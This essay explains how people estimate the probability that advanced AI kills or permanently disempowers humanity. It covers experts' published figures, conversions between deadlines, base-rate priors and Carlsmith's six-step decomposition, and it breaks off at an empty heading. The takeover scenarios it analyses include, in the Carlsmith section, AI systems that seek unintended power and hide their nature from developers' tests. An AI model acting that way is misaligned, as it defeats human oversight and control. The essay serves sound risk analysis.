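# Estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI before the technology is known

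## What is being estimated, and how to state the question

The probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill all humans or permanently take control of the future away from them. Researchers and journalists call this estimate p(doom), after P(x), the mathematical notation for the probability of x. The term probably goes back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning well. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers. Published estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported an estimate of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI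 scientist, put the probability below 0.01% in 2024.

In September 2026 one of these estimates reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reprinted the exchange.

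Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Hubinger was giving his own view and not a company estimate. In a follow-up post, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called the risk from current models "low". He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. So his figure concerns a machine that does not exist yet and an event that can happen at most once. A good part of the disagreement about these numbers comes from the difficulty of saying what "more than 10%" could mean for such an event.

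### The terms

Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and invention. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, requires superiority at all cognitive tasks, a definition he traces to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge. Elbalad News' *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات* applies the word even to systems that only match human abilities. A forecaster who uses this looser definition will expect superintelligence sooner and, presumably, fear it less.

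A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. It need not be hostile or broken. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working AI to do harm, and from systemic risks, where the spread of AI through an economy or political system produces a result that nobody intended. They add that most real cases would be mixtures. These distinctions affect which catastrophes an estimate counts. If terrorists use an AI to design a plague that kills everyone, AI has helped to cause the extinction, even though it did exactly what its users wanted.

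Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows an eventual recovery. Their examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This includes permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but never regain control over their future. Because existential catastrophe includes extinction as well as other outcomes, anyone's probability for it must be at least as high as their probability for extinction. Two people's estimates may differ widely simply because one is for extinction and the other is for existential catastrophe.

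### What kind of probability this is

Some probabilities are observed frequencies. An actuary who gives a forty-year-old a 0.2% chance of dying within the year has counted deaths among many forty-year-olds. Nobody can do this for superintelligence, because it hasn't been built, and if it killed everybody, no one would be left to record the result. There are records of loosely similar cases, such as earlier technologies or extinct species, but someone has to judge how similar they are, and that judgement is not a frequency.

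Other probabilities can be deduced from a model that people have good reason to trust. The chance of throwing a double six with two fair dice is 1 in 36, which follows from the assumption that all faces are equally likely. Astronomers can likewise calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, because the laws of motion are secure and the uncertainty comes from imprecise measurements of the orbit. AI research has no comparably well-established theory. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from AI, told the L.A. Times that people know what data they put into the models but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". Researchers would need that understanding to calculate the probability of a revolt from a network's design.

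The remaining interpretation is credence, a probability that expresses a degree of belief. Hubinger's credence that AI will kill everyone by 2036 is above 10% if he finds that outcome more plausible than drawing the red ball blindly from an urn with one red ball and nine white ones. Philosophers more often explain credence through betting, but this works poorly for extinction because nobody who bet on it could collect the winnings.

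Credences are personal, but the credences someone gives to an event and to its not happening must add up to 100%. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain would think £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and for one that pays £100 if it does not. If he bought both, he would lose £20 whatever the weather. Credences must also change when relevant evidence arrives. Over time, they can be checked against outcomes. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred different events and about ten of them happen, her 10% deserves some trust on the next question, although that question may well be harder than the previous hundred.

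Several people who know the field object to the numbers. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. If they mean that no frequency or accepted theory supports the figures, they are right, but that doesn't mean one can do without a credence. Abbass also said that the situation "is still controllable, and it can be managed". This is a judgement about how likely the bad outcome is, but without a number it can't be compared with his other judgements. Both attitudes appeared at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. According to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, former insiders warned that losing control of AI was "more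 likely than not", while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

Even one person can hold two estimates at once. In 2024, Hinton put the danger above 50% on his own reasoning alone, and at 10% to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Neither is a mistake, because the first reflects how the arguments look to him and the second reflects what he thinks he should believe given that able people disagree with him. A reader who sees only one estimate cannot tell from the number which question it answers.

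### What the machine will be, and what it would do

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI involves two different uncertainties. The first is whether anyone will build a superintelligence and, if so, when and how they will do it, and what goals it will end up with. The second is what it would do, given those goals and its situation. It might fight humans, ignore them, bargain with them or wait.

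Klainerman's doubts are almost entirely about the machine itself. He argues that present systems optimise objectives supplied by humans, that nobody has explained how this could produce new conceptual frameworks, and that the known examples of AI improving AI are far from a self-sustaining acceleration. He expects humans to keep doing the major redesigns for the foreseeable future. One could accept all of this and learn nothing about how a superintelligence would behave if he turned out to be wrong. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would have to have wants in order to want to kill us all. This objection concerns both the machine and its behaviour, because whether a machine has anything like wants depends on how its makers built and trained it, but would show only in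 what it did.

A little notation keeps the two apart. Let P(S) be the probability that someone builds a superintelligence by a certain date, and P(C | S) the probability of catastrophe by that date on the assumption that someone does, which makes it a conditional probability. If the catastrophe in question cannot happen without a superintelligence, then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S).

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will be built by 2036, and a 50% chance that it will end in catastrophe if it is. Ben puts these chances at 80% and 12.5%. Both report a p(doom) of 10%, but they disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. If a company announces next year that it has built a superintelligence, and both believe the announcement, Anna's p(doom) rises to 50% and Ben's to 12.5%.

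The uncertainties also shrink at different times. People learn more about what sort of machine is coming with every year of development. But before a superintelligence exists, they can study what it would do about humans who stood in its way only by argument and by experiments on weaker systems, which may be a poor guide.

### Fixing the outcome, the deadline and the conditions

People can't form a sensible credence about AI catastrophe, or compare it with someone else's, until the question specifies a definite outcome, a date and its assumptions. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes this lesson from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' predictions against events. A pundit who warns that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" can hardly be wrong, because he has defined neither the crisis nor "soon". Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective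 measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the event is everyone's death, though the definitions and the deadline are still useful in that case.

Few public figures come with all of this, and those that do often answer different questions.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated |
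| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | 50% | "doom" | none stated | someone creates a superintelligence |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | about 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation and no coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | none stated | developers build AI as fast as they can |
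| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | about 20% | normal life ends through death, enslavement or collateral damage | one year | none stated |

Hubinger's statement is among the clearest, but it still changed as others reported it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed ">10%" to "10%", which turns a lower bound into a point estimate and excludes the possibility that Hubinger believes, say, 40%. Maxwell also added the words "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger had meant that, his 10% would describe only futures without safeguards, and his overall figure would presumably be lower. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* could cause a subtler misreading. Taken literally, it gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which it might never do. Hubinger wrote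 "could" in one sentence and gave his percentage in the next, where he most naturally means the chance that AI does kill everyone.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". Scribner gives his estimate as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Neither wording mentions extinction. Both could include a war, a permanent dictatorship or an economic collapse from which people recovered after thirty years, so citing Amodei for a 25% chance of extinction misstates his estimate. Samuel Marks, who also works at Anthropic, explicitly included other outcomes when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in a post quoted by IBTimes Australia. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but the article quotes Christiano, an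 alignment researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Elbalad News reports that Christiano expects permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without much sturdier alignment, and that he says most people might then die. His wording still allows for futures in which humans lose control and some or all of them survive.

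The definition of the outcome should also specify its cause. Bengio's 2023 estimate of about 20% included the possibility that humans would use the technology against humanity. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gives 5% to 50% depending on the definition of doom, and counts every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays some causal part. Other things being equal, estimates for misaligned AI alone should be lower than either of these figures.

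Deadlines in these forecasts are easy to misread. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger "within the next decade", which sound alike but end about six years apart. Coxon had also told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Coxon's two dates are consistent, since control could be lost in 2027 and the deaths could follow in 2030, but a date is useful only if the reader knows which event it refers to. For anybody who wants to prevent the catastrophe, the date after which nobody can reverse it matters more than the date on which people die.

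The condition is the part of an estimate that most often gets lost. Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% over the next three years if there is neither regulation nor a joint slowdown by the companies, and said that both were still quite possible. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* explains the condition carefully, but its headline gives only the 70% and the three years. A forecast for the actual world requires two more numbers, which Williams did not supply: the probability *q* that regulation or a slowdown comes, and the risk *r* that remains if it does. The overall risk is then 0.7 × (1 − *q*) + *r* × *q*. If *q* is 50% and *r* is 10%, the overall risk is 40%; if *q* is 80% and *r* is 5%, it is 18%. These values are invented, but both pairs are consistent with everything Williams said.

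Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, instead gives a 50% chance of doom if someone creates a superintelligence, whenever that happens. His view is not necessarily gloomier than Hubinger's "more than 10%". Someone who agrees with Irving, takes doom to mean extinction, thinks it would quickly follow superintelligence and gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving by 2036 would estimate 12.5% for the decade, which is consistent with Hubinger's figure.

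Christiano's estimates show how much one person's probabilities can differ, without any change of mind, when the questions differ. In 2023 he gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. In November 2026 he expected "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if developers took the fastest and easiest route. He separately gave about a 20% chance that misaligned AI would, within a year, stop people from living normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opens with a coin toss over "the next year or so", which combines the probability from the first of these 2026 statements with the deadline from the second. A reader who remembers only "Christiano, 50%" from both years will conclude that his view hasn't changed, but the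 2023 figure was for a broader outcome and didn't rest on the same assumption about how people build the AI.

A single line can state the question better. In September 2026, the pseudonymous developer known as 15 put "P(humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI)" below 1%, because he expects people will always find ways to intervene. His estimate specifies an outcome, a cause and a date, so it is clear even to readers who find it far too optimistic. Gowers likewise says at the start that he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. For misaligned AI, the full question might be, "What is the probability that by the end of 2050 a misaligned AI has either driven humanity extinct or permanently disempowered it, over all the ways the technology and its regulation might develop?" One can also estimate the same probability assuming someone builds a superintelligence before that date. Anyone who gives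 both estimates also reveals roughly how likely they think superintelligence is by then.

### Converting between deadlines

Even well-stated estimates often have different deadlines. The simplest way to bring them together is to assume the same risk in every year. If the yearly risk is *h*, humanity comes through one year with probability 1 − *h* and through *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A total risk *R* over *n* years therefore corresponds to

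*h* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*).

If the risk is 10% over ten years, the chance of surviving is 0.9. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. This is slightly more than a tenth of the ten-year risk because the risk in later years applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. The table applies the formula to this and three other figures. The 2% is an invented example of a low estimate for the 24 years from 2026 to 2050. The 30% is a risk within five years, which Gowers remarks is not an extreme position in some circles.

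| Estimate | Yearly risk at a constant rate | Same rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in 24 years | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 30% in five years | 6.9% | 51% |
| 70% in three years | 33% | 98% |

Estimates of 2% by 2050 and 10% by 2036 seem to differ by a factor of five, but per year they differ by a factor of about twelve. When a probability is high, dividing it by the number of years badly understates the yearly rate. For a probability of 70% over three years, division gives 23% a year, while the true rate is 33%. If Williams's condition held for a decade, that rate would leave humanity about a one in fifty chance of avoiding catastrophe.

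A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for a technology whose abilities change from month to month, though it works well for radioactive atoms, which do not age. It is also hard to square with Hubinger's own view, since he thinks the risk from today's models is low and fears a later machine. A person who expects no risk for five years and then 2.1% a year for another five also has a ten-year total of 10%. But her estimate for the first five years is zero, whereas the constant rate gives 5.1%.

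The risk may also fall again. Perhaps the danger is concentrated in the period when the first superintelligences appear, and afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or people have learned to build such machines safely. Someone who believes this could estimate the risk at 10% for the coming decade and 12% for the coming century. Assuming a constant rate would turn her 10% into 65% over the century, which she has no reason to accept.

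Extrapolating from a short period to a longer one can mislead even when the true annual risk is constant, if nobody knows how large it is. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the risk of catastrophe is 2% every year or zero. Her probability of catastrophe is 9.1% over ten years and 43% over a hundred. Someone who knew only the ten-year figure and extended it at a constant rate would get 62% for the hundred years. The figures differ because each year humanity survives is some evidence that the risk is zero, so her estimate for the following year drops a little.

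No formula can convert an estimate like Irving's, which has a condition but no date, until someone supplies probabilities for when superintelligence arrives. Forecasters who want others to use their numbers do better to give several, say for 2030, 2040 and 2100, to show when they think the danger comes. The constant rate is then needed only for a rough first comparison between people who have given one number each.

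## Starting from a base rate when nothing quite like it has happened

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate a new one. For example, an insurance company can estimate how likely a driver is to crash by looking at the proportion of other drivers in the same city who crashed last year. Statisticians call that proportion the base rate. The company uses it as a prior, its probability before considering a given piece of evidence, and then adjusts it for what else it knows about the driver, such as her age.

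Forecasters use the same method for events that look unique. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but Tetlock argued that a Greek exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) quote his example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but deny that the method extends to extinction by AI. Unlike failed negotiations, human extinction has never happened, so its observed rate is zero in any reference class.

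Few people would conclude from an empty record that the probability of catastrophe is zero, so they need another way to choose a starting value. That choice matters more here than in most sciences, where new evidence soon outweighs a poor prior. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that evidence about existential risks is so sparse that the prior keeps a disproportionate influence on the result.

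### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem, in which someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *n* days. If she used the proportion of days with a sunrise as her estimate, she would be certain of the next one after only three mornings. Laplace instead assumed that the event has the same unknown probability *p* in every trial, that the trials are otherwise independent, and that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset. Zabell (1989) gives the general derivation.

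For an event that has never happened, the derivation is short. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The average chance of *n* + 1 trials without it is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing 1/(*n* + 2) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the probability that the next trial will be uneventful as well, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). So the probability that the event happens in the next trial is

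1/(*n* + 2),

and the same reasoning gives the probability that it happens at least once in the next *m* trials:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, makes Laplace's rule easier to picture by treating it as if one had already seen two imaginary trials before the real record began, one with the event and one without it. Norton, a philosopher of science, recounts that Laplace took five thousand years of history, which he counted as 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1.

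We can also apply the rule to the possibility that something humanity has built will destroy it. Here are three ways to count the trials.

| What counts as a trial | Trials without human extinction | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A transformative technology | 10 | 8.3% from the next one |
| A year since the first nuclear weapons | 80 | 24% over the next 25 years |
| A year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 0.008% over the next 25 years |

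All three probabilities are based on the same fact, that humans are still here. The two that cover the next 25 years differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 because they start counting from different dates. Starting in 1945 assumes that the years before nuclear weapons are irrelevant to the danger now, while starting from the origin of the species assumes that a year with advanced AI is as safe as a year in the Stone Age, which people who worry about AI deny. The third probability depends on how many technologies are counted, and there is no agreed list. With five of them the rule gives 14% for the next one, and with fifty it gives 1.9%.

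The length of a trial matters much less when the record is long. If one counts the nuclear age in months instead of years, the probability for the next 25 years rises only from 23.6% to 23.8%. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, the answer barely changes once the unit is short compared with the period of interest. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a version that doesn't depend on the unit. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, the probability that it occurs in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is again 23.8% in this case. One still has to decide whether the record begins in 1945 or 300,000 years ago.

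A more serious fault is that Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events to this. Someone who had applied the rule at the start of the nuclear age would have given humanity a 50% chance of dying out within a year and a 99% chance within eighty years. The 24% estimate for the next 25 years comes from updating those initial odds, which hardly anyone would have defended, on eighty years of survival.

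### The principle of indifference

Laplace's assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely applies the principle of indifference, under which people give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. A cruder application is the argument that the chance of AI destroying us is 50% because it either will or won't.

However, the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is "existential catastrophe" and "no existential catastrophe", catastrophe gets 50%. If it is "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "humans stay in control", catastrophe gets 67%. If one then splits the good outcome into a world where nobody builds a superintelligence, a world where it obeys people and a world where it leaves them alone, two of the five possibilities are catastrophic, and catastrophe gets 40%. The probability changes even though nobody has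 learned anything about AI. The rule of succession has the same problem, because somebody who claims to know nothing must still decide what counts as a trial.

Spreading belief evenly over *p* doesn't avoid this. According to *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an even spread means that a probability between 0 and 0.0001 should surprise us just as much as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare circumstances and so have probabilities very close to zero. A reader's comment below the piece adds that belief spread evenly over probabilities is not spread evenly over odds or their logarithms. The chance that *p* is below 1% is 1% if all values of *p* are equally likely, but 67% if *p* is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between one in a million and one.

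### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to reduce this arbitrariness by basing the starting assumption on other cases. He was estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human at no greater cost, which is less than superintelligence. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without reaching AGI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of reaching AGI in the 16 years to 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 91% chance of reaching it within ten years. That figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

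Davidson's method, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes as a generalisation of Laplace's rule, has four inputs. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial and how probable success was in the first trial. She also chooses how quickly failures should lower her estimate, which Davidson expresses as a number of imaginary successes seen in advance. With one imaginary success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the probability of success in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Over the next *m* trials it is

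*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson thought 2 far too low for an ambitious research project, and used four reference classes to find something better:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. After allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he got a first-year probability of about 1/300.
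- Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If the method gave each of them a high probability, it would predict an implausible number of upheavals per decade, so he took 1/100 as an upper limit.
- Developments that transformed work and society. There have been perhaps two in all of history, which suggests less than 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures. In a given year mathematicians settle about one in 170 of those still open. These were his best data, but he considered them the least relevant.

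Davidson settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. With one-year trials, the central value gives about 4% by 2036. The length of a trial is unimportant, because a forecaster who switches from years to months uses a lower first-trial probability to match the same history. But his estimates rose by a factor of two to four when he counted researchers' work or the growth of computing power instead of years, because he expected both to grow quickly. Averaging over several versions, he arrived at 8% and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems already were to the goal. A forecaster in 2026 would rely mostly on that evidence, so his 8% is now more useful as an example of the method than as a forecast.

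The same formula could be used for catastrophe. Counting the years since 1945, assuming a first-year probability of 1/1,000 lowers the estimated chance of extinction over the next 25 years from 24% to 2.3%. But eighty years of survival have lowered the yearly probability only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,080. The low estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed 1/1,000, which I would have to justify with other cases.

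### Freitas-Groff's six classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Freitas-Groff looked for such cases and applied them to catastrophe itself. He estimated the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years of its arrival, and the share of humanity's present resources that it comes to control in that time. Some of his six reference classes apply to only one of these estimates.

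| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extinction* | | | |
| More intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions | Chance that a threatening one ends humanity | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
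| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| *Control* | | | |
| AI systems to date | Share of the economy, if trends continue | 34–69% | 30.5% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Past inventions | Chance that a major one transforms the world | 1.3–18% | 14% |
| More intelligent species | Share of resources they captured | almost 0–50% | 6% |

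Within each class, he began with equal weights and reduced them for measures that largely repeated one another. Across classes, he gave the most weight to intelligent species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the others. He calls the work rough, and the 30.5% average for AI's share of the economy must contain a mistake, because an average cannot be smaller than every number that went into it.

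Freitas-Groff's treatment of species shows how much judgement a single reference class can require. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have caused no such extinctions, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. Averaged over some 450 primate species, the rate is 0.11%. He also had to decide how fast an AI would act, since humans took thousands of years. He gave half the weight to ordinary time, in which an AI would cause few extinctions in fifty years, and half to time measured in computations, by which it would catch up with human history.

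The result also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary weighted average of his extinction estimates is about 4%, while a geometric average, which gives more weight to very small values, is about 0.03%. Overall, he put the prior for human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the prior for AI control over current human resources between 5% and 60%, with averages of roughly 16% to 26%.

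Control comes out more likely than extinction because it has many precedents. Humans have taken over much of the Earth's land, governments and companies hold a large part of the world's wealth, and a few inventions have transformed society, but no invention has killed everyone. Existing trends in automation also point towards AI running much of the economy. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because most of the control estimates are shares of resources, so 20% may mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of them. Control also need not be bad, since an AI could run factories on human instructions. Freitas-Groff therefore places the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, between his ranges for extinction and control.

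### Whether a poor class is better than none

Narayanan and Kapoor think exercises of this kind cannot produce a meaningful number. They argue that a reference class is useful to the extent that similar processes produce the past cases and the new one. Past car accidents are a good guide to future ones, and an insurer who picks a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. But the main uncertainties about AI are whether anyone can build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. In their view, we can learn nothing about either from the extinction of the mammoths, the industrial revolution or past industrial accidents.

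This is a strong objection to presenting 4% from Freitas-Groff's tables as a measurement. His highest estimate is more than a thousand times his lowest, and people who prefer a higher or lower number can choose a different class, which forecasters call reference class tennis. Beard and colleagues describe a similar failure in a field with far more data, where two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research and got answers that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

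Even a reference class too poor to supply a starting value can rule some out, at least until their supporters produce special evidence. Freitas-Groff found that only the megafauna gave an extinction rate in the middle or high double digits, so anyone who starts at 95% has to explain why a superintelligence would be deadlier to humans than humans were to the megafauna. A good explanation may be that a superintelligence could be further ahead of us than we were of those animals, and Freitas-Groff accepts that the most intelligent species may be the most relevant one. He also found that 62% to 80% of large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Someone who expects superintelligence to appear abruptly could use this to argue for a higher prior.

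People who start at one in a million face the same demand. They might point to inventions that once looked threatening but did not end the world. For one of his estimates, Freitas-Groff counted about ten categories of such inventions. If each had carried a 37% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all, so the record is strong evidence against risks that high. But if each had carried a 5% risk, the chance of surviving all ten would have been 60%. Surviving ten is therefore compatible with a 5% risk from the eleventh, and is far too little evidence to support an estimate of one in a million.

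The objection therefore still applies to the values in between. If two people start at 1% and 10%, they can't tell from any reference class who is right, so they will have to argue about superintelligence itself.

### Survivors see only survival

The evidence against high risks is weaker than it looks, because nobody can observe a record in which humanity died out. People who study the past must belong to a species that survived it, however dangerous it was. Beard and colleagues call the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow".

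If a thousand worlds each face a 5% risk of extinction every year, and another thousand face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, about 17 of the dangerous worlds and 999 of the safe ones will still have inhabitants after eighty years. An inhabitant who regards herself as a random survivor from all these worlds should be 98% confident that hers is one of the safe ones. If she thinks instead that she could only have found herself in a world that survived, she may conclude that its survival is no evidence that it is safe, since she would have seen survival in a dangerous world too. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct.

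Freitas-Groff expects the problem to distort estimates of ancient natural dangers more than estimates of recent man-made ones. It doesn't hide the extinction of the megafauna, because humans survived to dig up the bones. Near misses, such as a nuclear war that almost happened, are also visible because people are still alive to count them. Beard and colleagues report a proposal by Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, to include near misses when estimating the probability of rare events.

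## Breaking the outcome into steps

A forecaster who gets little help from past cases can ask what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and how likely each part of that is. This method, decomposition, splits the outcome into steps, gives each a conditional probability and multiplies them. If catastrophe requires three events A, B and C, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

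The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any events, however they influence one another. An estimate built on it can still be badly wrong if the forecaster uses the wrong probabilities or if catastrophe doesn't require all three events.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies the method to one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks. It concerns "APS" systems, meaning advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate model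 of what power over people would let them do. They may be mediocre at everything else, so they need not be superintelligent.

In the table, each probability assumes that all the steps above it have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
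| Difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

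The feasibility figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He thinks people will want systems that plan because so many valuable tasks seem to need planning, but he leaves a 20% chance that collections of narrow programs do those tasks instead. He is torn on difficulty. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a developer only needs one that behaves well in the situations it meets. The developer can also limit the system's abilities, monitor it and test it before release. Tests would expose many dangerous systems unless the systems hid what they were like.

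If the earlier steps have happened, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage at 65%, because dangerous systems would be tempting by then and some company would probably use one, though earlier accidents may have taught people caution. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he doesn't assume that an AI that had done that much harm could go on to defeat humanity. He puts the chance of disempowerment, given that damage, at 40%.

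He was unsure of the resulting 5%. Low values for every step gave about 1%, high values gave about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also treated the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without following all six steps. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

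In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no reasons and no new values for the steps. Alex Bates, a health economist, looked for new values when he wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and found none. Small changes to each step would have been enough, since 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10.4%. If he had only become certain of feasibility and incentives, his estimate would have risen to 9.9%. The new total therefore doesn't show whether he became more worried about how AI would behave or only came to expect advanced AI sooner.

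### What each step takes for granted

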